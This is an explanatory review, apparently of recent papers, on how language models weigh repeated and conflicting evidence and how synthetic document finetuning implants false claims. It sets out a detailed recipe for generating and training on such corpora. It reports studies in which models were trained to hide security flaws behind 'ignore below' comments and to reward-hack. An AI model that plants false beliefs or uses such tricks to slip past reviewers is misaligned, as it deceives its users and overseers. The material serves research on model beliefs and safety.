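This is good evidence that repeated text matters more than a count of names, but it doesn't show that models ignore independent agreement. A second account's name adds only a few tokens to a heading and may be easy for a model to overlook, whereas a second table repeats every field. Schuster and colleagues also did not test two accounts that gave the same date in their own words, so their result applies only to verbatim repetition.

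### How much should a second copy count?

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so its effect on the log-odds is additive. Suppose the registry's table favours 1986 by 3 to 1, and each independent account favours 1987 by 2 to 1. With one account against the registry, the odds are 3:2 for 1986 (log-odds of 0.41). A second independent account changes them to 3:4 (−0.29), and 1987 becomes the better answer. A copy of the first account's table should leave the odds at 3:2.

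The models responded to the copy almost as if it were a second account. This describes their answers, but it doesn't show that anything inside the network adds up log-odds or predict the effect of further copies. If each copy counted equally, four would bring the odds to 3:16 and eight to 3:256, but the effect might level off after two. Schuster and colleagues compared one copy with two, and that comparison can't distinguish these possibilities.

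One possible cause is copying. When a table appears twice, the attention heads that pass on information from the prompt can copy its date from two places, which could raise that date's probability. But the models answered with a letter, so they also had to match the date to the option that contained it. Schuster and colleagues measured only output probabilities, so they did not test this explanation.

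### Warning the model, and retraining it

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved answers back towards the more credible source. It generally helped more against two copies from one account than against two tables from different accounts, as one would hope. In most cases, however, it didn't restore the ranking a model had shown without repetition. Schuster and colleagues single out the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, as the exception.

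They then tried training. Their method is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of another. The teacher is the original model, with its weights frozen. The student is the same model plus a low-rank adapter. Each training example has a plain prompt U, with one table per source, and a prompt R that is identical except that one of the tables appears twice. The student should answer both prompts as the teacher answers U:

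L = λ · KL(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) · KL(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's answers to plain prompts unchanged, and the second penalises it when repetition changes its answer. The weight λ was 0.2, so the second term counted four times as much. (An appendix gives λ as 200, which must be a slip, because it would make the second weight negative and reward the student for being swayed.)

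For example, suppose the teacher gives the two dates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on the plain prompt. Before training, the student gives the same probabilities on that prompt, so the first divergence is zero. On the prompt with the duplicate, the student's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The second divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18, and the loss is 0.8 times that, about 0.15. Training adjusts the adapter to reduce this loss.

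Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 conflicts drawn from 12 of the fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. They tested it on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as the sources. The figures below are percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

| Conflict in the test | Change caused by repetition, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
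|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The top row is the basis for the paper's main claims that the method removes up to 79.2 per cent of repetition bias and keeps at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences. In the bottom row, the preference for government nearly tripled. That may be welcome, but the loss is meant to preserve the teacher's preferences.

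The credibility instruction may explain some of these changes. The "after" figures come from the trained model with an instruction to assess sources, and the "before" figures come from the original model without one. Giving both models the instruction would isolate the effect of training. Gemma 3 4B is also one of the smallest of the 13 models, and the method may work differently on larger ones.

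A model can also learn to discount repetition too much. Training brought the effect of two accounts with a table each closer to that of two accounts sharing one table. This is right when the tables are identical, but two witnesses who each wrote their own report should count for more than one. Deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues argue that real search results are harder to deduplicate, and that deleting similar pages without considering their sources would discard genuine agreement.

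### The illusory truth effect

People are also more likely to accept a statement they have encountered before. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, college students judged the validity of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The students rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Schuster and colleagues compare their own result to this effect and cite a 1992 human study in which repetition overrode the credibility of the source.

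The similarity may be superficial, because a student who sees a statement again after two weeks may have forgotten where it came from, while a model has every copy and every source label in its prompt at once.

Familiarity can also raise ratings other than truth. People often like things more after seeing them several times (the mere exposure effect). If repetition also raises a model's ratings of how important and interesting a statement is, the effect isn't specific to truth. Griffin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer in use. Repetition raised its truth ratings but didn't significantly change its ratings of importance, interest or sentiment.

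Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated the test on four newer models in a simulated social media feed. They told the model to act as a user and showed it five feeds of four posts each. The model could comment on, reshare or ignore the posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 each appeared once. In the same conversation, they then asked the model to rate the repeated post and three new statements from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

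| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

(GPT-5-nano's differences for truth and importance were not statistically significant.)

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's result to mere exposure, since its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. But Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings also rose substantially, so much of the increase in its truth ratings may come from familiarity too. Llama's truth ratings rose by only a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, an increase that is statistically significant mainly because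 the experiment collected 336,000 ratings.

The effect also depended on how true a statement had seemed without repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line for each model:

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

Here r is the average rating when the statement is new, r′ is the average when it has been repeated, and 4 is the middle of the scale. In one set of runs, Gemma's truth ratings had an offset of 0.868 and a tilt of −0.365. Repetition therefore raises a statement that Gemma would have rated 2 to about 3.6, but raises one that it would have rated 6 only to about 6.1. Ratings rose most for statements that Gemma would otherwise have rated as false.

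The design can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure, because the models never rated the posts they had seen only once. Seeing the post in one feed might have been enough. The models' own comments also stayed in the conversation, so a model that had commented approvingly on a post five times might have rated it as true to be consistent with those comments.

The rest of the feed also strongly affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for 25.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements (24.3 per cent). A researcher who uses only one set of surrounding documents could easily mistake their influence for an effect of repetition.

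Repeated falsehoods have also affected models differently in other experiments. Bouleimen and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which repeated false information quickly reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 13B but had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

In contrast, Schuster's models, which included Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all moved the same way. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Schuster's models had to choose between two fictional values using only the tables, while Bouleimen's rated general statements one at a time and could draw on their training. Repetition may decide between two claims when a model has no other basis for choosing, without changing a judgement that the model can make on other grounds.

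### Earlier and later documents

The order of the documents can also affect the answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave seven models 5,781 problems with conflicting evidence. Some problems had one correct answer. Others required a summary that fairly represented every document, for instance when the documents described different people or places with the same name.

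Yang and colleagues measured how much each document contributed to a summary using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They used a separate small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to calculate how probable the summary was given each possible subset of the documents. A document's contribution is the average increase in the log-probability of the summary when that document is added to a subset. The scores agreed only moderately well with human judgements of balance, about as well as two human judges agreed with each other.

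When Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries about things that share a name, the first document accounted for 69.0 per cent of the total contribution. Each of these tasks had about three documents, so an equal share would have been about a third. The imbalance was smaller in the other kinds of summary. Yang and colleagues describe a consistent bias towards earlier evidence and report that they reduced it without retraining the model, by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote.

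The SMeL test shows that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Ahdritz and Kleiman had shuffled the documents at random, so they could compare a model's accuracy when the reliable source came first with its accuracy when the unreliable one did. For conflicts between a Wikipedia article and a Reddit post, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were:

| Model | Change in accuracy when the reliable source came first (percentage points) |
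|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +12.0 to +26.7 |
| GPT-4o | −29.0 to −15.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8.7 to +5.6 |
| o3-mini | −2.1 to +4.0 |

Llama favoured the earlier source in nearly every pairing of sites, while GPT-4o often favoured the later one, and Gemma and o3-mini mostly showed no clear effect. Other model families therefore may not share the strong preference for the first document that Yang and colleagues found in a Llama model.

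Position bias could also account for part of the repetition effect. Suppose a model always follows the first table. With one social media table and one government table, it gives the social media value half the time across the two orders. With a second social media table, it gives that value two-thirds of the time, because a social media table comes first in two of the three possible orders. This is a rise of about 17 points without any sensitivity to repetition, and a model that always follows the last table would show the same rise. Schuster and colleagues averaged over all orders, which doesn't remove this advantage. However, the average change they found for a single repeated account was 30 points, too large for position alone to explain.

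### Does the model report the disagreement?

When two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source, the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. In Schuster's main experiment, the model had to choose A or B. A further test added the option "Can't be answered". When the tables had no sources, seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 3 per cent, and only Qwen2.5 32B went above half, at 59.4 per cent. Adding source names changed these figures very little for most models. Eleven models still ranked the four types of source as they had before, so the forced choice had not created the preferences among sources.

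Models are even less likely to decline to answer when a single document gives an answer and nothing contradicts it. In another part of the SMeL test, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o and o3 repeated the document's figure in more than 99 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated it least often, in 37.3 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the type of source.

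Yet o3 usually chose the right source when two documents conflicted. It seems to use source quality when it has to choose between answers, but not when the documents give only one.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also asked for summaries based on one reliable and one unreliable document, each containing a different fact. The fact from the unreliable document appeared in 40.7 to 86.7 per cent of o3's summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction wasn't a factual source, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

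Liu and colleagues devised ConflictScore to measure how well a longer response deals with disagreement. The method has three steps:

1. A language model breaks the response into individual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to it.
3. The score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A second score takes the number of contradicting documents as a fraction of all those that support or contradict a claim, and averages this over the claims.

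Lower is better on both scores. For example, if a leaflet gives 1938 as the year the Marrowby Bridge opened and a council record gives 1931, the claim "The bridge opened in 1938" counts as conflicted, because the leaflet supports it and the record contradicts it. The claim "Sources disagree on whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1938" is not conflicted, because each document supports part of it.

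In a test of 100 controversial topics, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B each wrote three-paragraph reports from web pages that disagreed. Between 50 and 56 per cent of the claims in the reports were conflicted. Prompts that asked for caution and balance changed that share by only a few percentage points, and the most detailed instructions made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

Some of these reports may have been more balanced than their scores suggest. If a report attributes 1938 to the leaflet and 1931 to the council record, the first step may split the sentence into two claims, one for each year. Both then count as conflicted, although the reader has learned that the sources disagree. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why the detailed instructions, which asked for attribution, didn't help more.

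Models can also use the scores to correct their answers. Liu and colleagues had four models use web pages to answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They then told each model which conflicts ConflictScore had found and asked it to answer again. Accuracy rose from 84.85 to 88.96 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points for the others. Telling the models to pay attention to the evidence, without giving them the scores, produced smaller gains.

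A few answers got worse after the feedback. One model was asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore and correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer and cited four pages in support. Liu and colleagues attribute the mistake to a majority of authoritative-looking but misleading sources. ConflictScore gives every page equal weight, so four pages that had copied one error would count as four separate sources.

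## How does training on documents install a claim, and what does variety add to repetition?

Four web pages that copy the same error can change a model's answer while they are in its prompt. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) also relies on documents that agree with each other, but it trains the model on tens of thousands of them.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues set out the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025). They took most of it from earlier work by Greenblatt's and Marks's groups and added a revision step. Slocum and colleagues refined it that October and tested which features of the documents matter. Varying the documents hardly changed a model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but made the model much more likely to use the claim when it reasoned about something else.

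### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Both groups used a false claim about baking. The standard oven temperature for a cake is 350°F (177°C). In the false version, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F (232°C) and put frozen butter in the batter. Turning this claim into a collection of documents takes six steps (the document types and ideas below are invented):

1. The researchers start from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For the cake claim, it might explain why professionals prefer a hotter oven and how this affects their recipes and equipment.
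2. A language model draws a list of key facts from this description. One is that bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and another is that they use frozen butter.
3. For each key fact, the model lists types of document that might naturally mention it, such as a cookery textbook, an oven manual or a newspaper food column.
4. The model expands each type into specific ideas. The food column might become an article on why sponges sink, or a profile of a pastry chef.
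5. The model writes several full documents from each idea.
6. The model criticises each document and rewrites it to remove mistakes, such as a stray mention of 350°F.

The universe context makes the claim more believable by giving reasons and evidence for it. Slocum and colleagues print the context for the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices matching Fibonacci ratios. It includes an invented discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund that profited from the finding. A full description also settles questions that a bare claim leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, writers would need to know whether a year on Earth was still the same length, or their documents could contradict each other.

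The lists of document types and ideas provide variety. A model given the same request 40,000 times would probably write many similar articles. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, used SDF to make a model add a particular marker to its output. It started with 11 key facts and asked for 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas. At one to ten documents per idea, with the number chosen at random, the total is between 33,000 and 330,000 documents.

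The revision step appears to help less than first reported. Wang and colleagues originally found that it drastically increased belief in the claim. They later discovered that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context. Some drafts were therefore inconsistent, and the revision step had been repairing them. Once they fixed the bug, the benefit was "more modest". Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of revision helped, while a second made no difference or slightly weakened the effect.

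Each document has about 500 tokens, so the usual set of 40,000 comes to 20 million tokens. Generating a set cost Slocum's group about $80 per claim with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano.

### The training step

Slocum and colleagues mostly trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that already follows instructions and holds conversations. They nevertheless trained it on the documents as plain text, as in pretraining, with an algorithm that reduces this loss:

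L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens in the document)

The sum covers the N tokens that count towards the loss. Suppose a document contains "Preheat the oven to 450°F" and "450" is a single token. Before training, the model might give "450" a probability of 0.02 and "350" a probability of 0.90. The token "450" then adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. If training raises its probability to 0.80, it adds about 0.22.

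Training also lowers the probability of the right answer. The model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes up the actual token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and pushes down each other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. In the example, the upward push on "450" is 0.98 and the downward push on "350" is 0.90, so the document makes "350" less likely at that point without mentioning it. The pushes shrink as the model learns to predict "450". Once "450" has a probability of 0.80, the upward push is only 0.20.

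A model trained only on these documents tends to bring up their subject where it doesn't belong. One of Slocum's claims concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In one example, someone asks what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and the reply mentions Relyvrio.

Slocum and colleagues use two measures against this. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages that have nothing to do with the claim. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and leave the tag out of the loss, so the model sees it but doesn't learn to write it. Because so many of the documents open with the same subject, a model trained without the tag can predict its training text better by always tending to write about that subject. The tag lets the model limit this tendency to text that follows the tag. The model still gives the false answer when someone asks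 about the subject in a conversation without the tag.

When Slocum's group left out the web pages, the model mentioned the claim more often in unrelated answers. When they included the tag in the loss, the claim took hold less firmly on some tests. They tried other ways of hiding part of the text from the loss, such as skipping the first third of every document, but some of these also weakened the claim. Training on only 8,000 synthetic documents reduced the unwanted mentions too, but it also weakened the claim. Even with the tag and the web pages, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original model did.

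Both groups usually trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for one epoch, meaning one pass through the documents. Their adapters had rank 64, so each of the two thin grids was 64 numbers wide. A rank-1 adapter did much worse after one epoch but gave Slocum's group strong results after ten, so a small adapter can install a false claim with more training. Wang and colleagues got better results on egregiously false claims by adjusting all of Llama's weights instead of using an adapter.

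Slocum's group also trained models on invented conversations. In one, a user designing a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on cake temperatures, and the assistant recommends 450°F and lists a real textbook among its sources. Conversations worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's words and the assistant's. Training was less effective at installing the claim when the loss covered only the assistant's words, as is standard practice.

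OpenAI's finetuning service accepts only conversations and trains only on the assistant's replies. Wang and colleagues therefore put the tag in the user's message and a whole document in the reply. This installed the claims more strongly but badly damaged GPT-4o-mini's performance on general tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama lost little performance under ordinary SDF.

### How many documents it takes

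Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted them into four groups by how much each contradicts what the model has learned.

| Group | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
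| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |

In models trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, the false answers typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about subtle falsehoods and earlier events. Adding more documents still made models more likely to favor the false version of egregious claims. It had the same effect for all the claims on a harder test, in which the model reads both the true and the false universe context and decides which is more likely.

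A full SDF corpus is about 1/750,000 the size of the text on which Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B, although very little of that pretraining text was about cakes.

Other researchers have used similar numbers of documents. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 for each of 25 models trained on a single fact. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used 40,000 for the cake claim, 60,000 for an invented dwarf planet and 80,000 for the claim that the results of sums depend on where one does them.

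Document counts are a poor basis for comparison, however, because documents vary in length. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. Those documents averaged about 3,600 tokens, seven times the length of Slocum's, and totalled about 200 million tokens, ten times Slocum's total.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which claims would take hold. They used multiple-choice questions that offer a true and a false answer, and recorded the probability that the original model gave each one before any training. The score for a claim is an average over its questions:

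s = average of ln [ p(false) / (p(false) + p(true)) ]

If the false answers get 30 per cent of the combined probability on every question, s is −1.20. If they get 1 per cent, s is −4.61. On most tests, an S-shaped curve based on this score accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims after training (r² near 0.6). Researchers can calculate the score before they generate any documents. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

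That figure is rough because it comes from only 24 claims. The groups also differ in topic, since the plausible claims are mostly news events and the implausible ones are mostly about science and history. News events might be easier to implant for reasons other than plausibility, perhaps because fewer pretraining documents discuss them.

Prompting doesn't reliably make up for a weak result from SDF. Slocum's group added the false claim to the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) of models that had already gone through SDF. The share of false answers rose slightly for subtle falsehoods and earlier events, but fell significantly for egregious claims.

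### Copies or new documents?

Slocum's group ran two experiments that bear on whether a model needs 40,000 different documents or whether a few would do if repeated often enough. The first varied how different the documents were while keeping their number fixed, and the second varied how often the model trained on each document while keeping the amount of training fixed.

In the first, every corpus had 40,000 documents, but the number of distinct prompts used to generate them varied. The least varied corpus used a single prompt, which asked for paraphrases of the universe context. Its documents were all worded differently but covered the same content.

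Slocum and colleagues then tested the models directly and indirectly. In direct tests, they asked about the claim itself, such as the right oven temperature for a cake. In indirect tests, they gave the model a task where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. One such task was to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

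More prompts made little difference on the direct tests but a large difference on the indirect ones. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases will answer 450°F when asked, but is much less likely to account for the hotter oven in a budget. Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to connect the claim with its existing knowledge.

Another possibility is that a diverse corpus covers more of the claim's consequences. If one of the documents is an invoice from an oven repair firm, the model may have been trained on something very close to the answer to the budget question. It would then need less reasoning than the test seems to require. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a test could do so by removing every document that mentions oven wear or maintenance from the corpus, then asking the same question.

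The single-prompt corpus also contained paraphrases of a description, while the others contained articles, textbook chapters and so on, so some of the gain may come from the change of form. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of tokens, Slocum's group found that documents worked better than plain explanatory text on the same claim.

Wang and colleagues had earlier found that paraphrases could do nearly as well as documents. They trained one model on a million tokens of reworded universe context and another on a million tokens of revised documents. The two did about equally well when they had to read both descriptions and choose between them. This fits Slocum's result, because the models were being asked about the claim directly. This test alone would suggest that variety adds almost nothing, but Wang's group did further work.

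The second experiment tests verbatim repetition more directly. Slocum's group normally trains on eight synthetic documents at a time, so one pass through 40,000 takes 5,000 steps. Here they kept the 5,000 steps but used fewer documents. With 2,000 documents, for example, the model trained on each one 20 times.

Training on substantially fewer documents did not weaken the effect for the more plausible claims, but it did for egregious ones. One egregious claim was that human reviewers skip any computer code that follows an "ignore below" comment. The share of answers to open-ended questions that agreed with this claim fell from 80 per cent with 40,000 documents to 50 per cent with 2,000 documents and the same amount of training.

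Wang and colleagues had used a version of this claim to trap a model. They instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote and used SDF to teach it that reviewers ignore code below such comments. The model sometimes added the comments, which could lead a reviewer to the flaws. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so this trap didn't need SDF.

On direct questions, variety made little difference in the first experiment but mattered for egregious claims in the second. This may be because the first experiment never repeated a text word for word. Even its least varied corpus had 40,000 separately generated paraphrases. Together, the results suggest that varied wording helps install an implausible claim in the first place, and that varied topics and genres help the model apply a claim elsewhere. The evidence about wording comes mainly from the egregious claims in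 a single set of experiments.

The loss may explain why repeated text becomes less useful. After many passes, the model can predict a document almost word for word. If "450" has a probability of 0.99 in that document, the upward push is only 0.01, even if the model still gives "350" a higher probability after any other wording. In a new document, "450" follows different words, so its probability is lower and the push is stronger. Neither group tested this explanation. In Wang's experiments, each additional pass through the same documents still increased agreement with the claim.

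In the previous section's experiments with prompts, a second copy of a table moved the answer almost as much as a table from a second account. Training on plausible claims looks similar, since repeating old documents can substitute for adding new ones. But even the smaller training sets contained a variety of documents. None of these studies trained a model on one document 40,000 times, so they don't show what repetition alone would do.

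### Paraphrase before and after SDF

The idea that a model needs to be trained on a fact in several forms is older than SDF. Berglund and colleagues in 2023, and Allen-Zhu and Li in separate work, found that models often couldn't use a fact from their training text unless the text included paraphrases of it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang and colleagues went beyond rewording single sentences and generated whole synthetic documents for further pretraining. These studies are now mainly of historical interest, partly because most such work added new information, whereas SDF usually has to overcome an answer the model already gives.

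Berglund's group studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training documents that does not appear in the prompt. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, showed that this can affect behaviour. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in scoring but contained no examples of it, and found that this could make a model exploit such flaws more or less often. They describe the work as preliminary, but it shows why indirect tests matter, because a model can learn to act on a description without having seen the action.

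*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tested ways to teach a model the contents of a set of documents by training it on synthetic rewrites of them. Each additional batch of rewritten text helped less than the one before. Two of the methods produced varied styles but often returned to the same topics. A third asked for text about different people, places or things, so it covered more topics, but its documents were similar in style. The paper suggests that this lack of variety becomes a problem at large scale, for example when there is more than 100 times as much synthetic text as original text.

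The proposed remedy, Focal Rewriting, varies both. The model doing the rewriting receives a question along with the original document, and has to produce a text that would help someone answer that question. From the same cookery book, one question might lead to a guide to sunken sponges and another to a comparison of electricity costs. With this method, accuracy followed a log-linear relationship:

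accuracy = a + b × log(number of synthetic tokens)

Each tenfold increase in text adds the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added five points, going from 10 million to 100 million would add another five. Each gain still takes far more text than the last, but the gains no longer shrink as they did before.

The result supports Slocum's finding that topics matter as well as wording, but it has a similar ambiguity. Documents written to answer questions may help because they are more varied, or because they resemble the test questions. The study taught models the contents of existing documents, so its log-linear relationship may not hold for a claim that contradicts what a model has already learned.

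*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found in its review of related work that researchers building such corpora commonly vary document types, scenarios, framings and ideas while keeping the content consistent. Some also have the documents explain the reasons behind a behaviour they want the model to learn, since earlier work found that examples with explanations are more effective than examples that only show the right action.

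### Consistency, realism and credible sources

A large, varied corpus gives its writers many chances to make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues tested which mistakes matter by starting with a deliberately poor set of documents and having Claude revise them with a different aim each time. Some of the original documents contradicted the universe context, some mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

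Making the documents more consistent with the universe context helped substantially, as did stating its contents more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. An article that plainly gives 450°F is therefore more useful than a convincing magazine feature that only hints at a hot oven or mistakenly gives 350°F. How much consistency helps depends on how inconsistent the documents were to begin with, as Wang's bug showed.

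Revision can make documents look less authentic while making them more effective. Wang and colleagues found that models rated the revised documents as more consistent but more obviously machine-written. Before any finetuning, Slocum's group had Llama rate the documents it would later train on. Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. A model that can spot a fake when asked won't necessarily discount it during training.

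Synthetic text did at least as well as real text in one comparison. Wang's group collected real news stories about events after the model's training data ended, and generated synthetic documents about the same events. The real stories were twice as long on average, so the group matched the two sets by number of tokens. Both taught the model the news about equally well. The events were true and the model had no earlier answer to overcome, so the comparison doesn't show how well real documents would teach a false claim about cakes.

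The names in a document made no difference either. Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise their final corpus in three ways. It replaced every invented person and institution with a well-known, credible one, used believable fictional names, or removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. The models agreed with the false claims to the same extent each time.

This is surprising given the experiments with prompts, in which Schuster's models favoured government agencies over social media accounts. But those models had to choose between two documents that gave different answers, and the source's name was one of the few differences between them. The synthetic documents in an SDF corpus all support the same claim, so the model has no conflicting document to compare them with.

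Krasheninnikov's group suggested in 2024 that models can learn during training to give more weight to documents that look reliable. A model can probably learn this only if its training text includes both reliable and unreliable documents and training rewards distinguishing them. Slocum's corpora did not include this contrast, so Slocum's result doesn't rule out credibility having an effect when sources disagree.

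The style of the documents had a small effect. When Claude replaced technical terms with everyday language, agreement with the false claims fell on some tests, especially the one in which the model compares the true and false universe contexts. Those contexts are full of technical language, which a model trained on the simplified documents would have seen less often. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so Slocum's group could not tell whether the loss of technical terms or the loss of detail caused the drop.

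## What does a model learn when its training documents contradict or deny a claim?

Everything in an SDF corpus supports the same claim, but ordinary training text often contradicts itself. Some documents about the Marrowby Bridge might give its opening year as 1931 and others as 1938. A document might mention 1938 only to deny it. Or a model might first learn 1938 and later train on documents that give 1931.

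When documents make rival claims, the model is usually more likely to repeat the more common one, and it can learn a falsehood that follows a consistent rule nearly as well as the truth. Denials do not reliably keep a model from learning a claim, because a text that rejects the claim also trains the model to produce its words. There is much less evidence about correcting a claim after a model has learned it.

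### The compression argument

Language models often assign more probability to the right answer even though their training text contains many wrong ones. One proposed explanation is that true statements are easier to compress. If a model gives a token probability p, a compression program can use the model to store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. Training that lowers the loss therefore also lets the program store the text in fewer bits.

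The minimum description length principle extends this idea to the choice between explanations. It favours the explanation M of some data D that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the explanation and L(D | M) is the length of whatever the explanation leaves unpredicted. Imagine 5,000 sums, each printed once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The rules of arithmetic cover all the right answers in one short description. If each wrong answer is a random pick from 12 equally likely errors, recording it takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, which comes to roughly 17,900 bits for the whole set. But if every wrong answer is three too high, "add three" covers them all.

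If the argument is right, training should favour the truth over random errors, but not over a consistent false system. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a corrupted one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

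### Counting all the wrong answers

Comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half the solutions are correct, and spreads the other half of its probability evenly over 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 0.04, so the correct solution is 12 times as probable as any one error, although the model has no preference for correct solutions over errors as a group.

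Krestnikov's main measure therefore adds up all the errors that the program generating the corpus could have made:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 0.5, however many forms the errors take. The table compares the two measures, in per cent. The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions were the same length, because the false ones were slightly shorter on average and shorter text tends to have a higher probability.

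| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats the one in the corpus | Random errors: share for the correct solution | One false rule: share for the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 49.3 |

The largest of these models preferred the correct solution to random errors, but by 9 points rather than the 37 in the simple comparison. None of the models preferred the correct solution to a single false rule.

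Small models give some probability to text that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related set of problems with no false solutions, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct answer only 64.1 per cent of the total, while an 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7 per cent. In a second corpus, where Krestnikov didn't pair every correct solution with a wrong one, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters (57.6 per cent).

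When half the solutions to a problem are correct, the loss is lowest if the model gives the correct one a probability of exactly 50 per cent. The extra 9 points in the 59 per cent result therefore seem to come from how a model of this size learns and generalises, and further training might reduce them.

### What happened to the compression explanation

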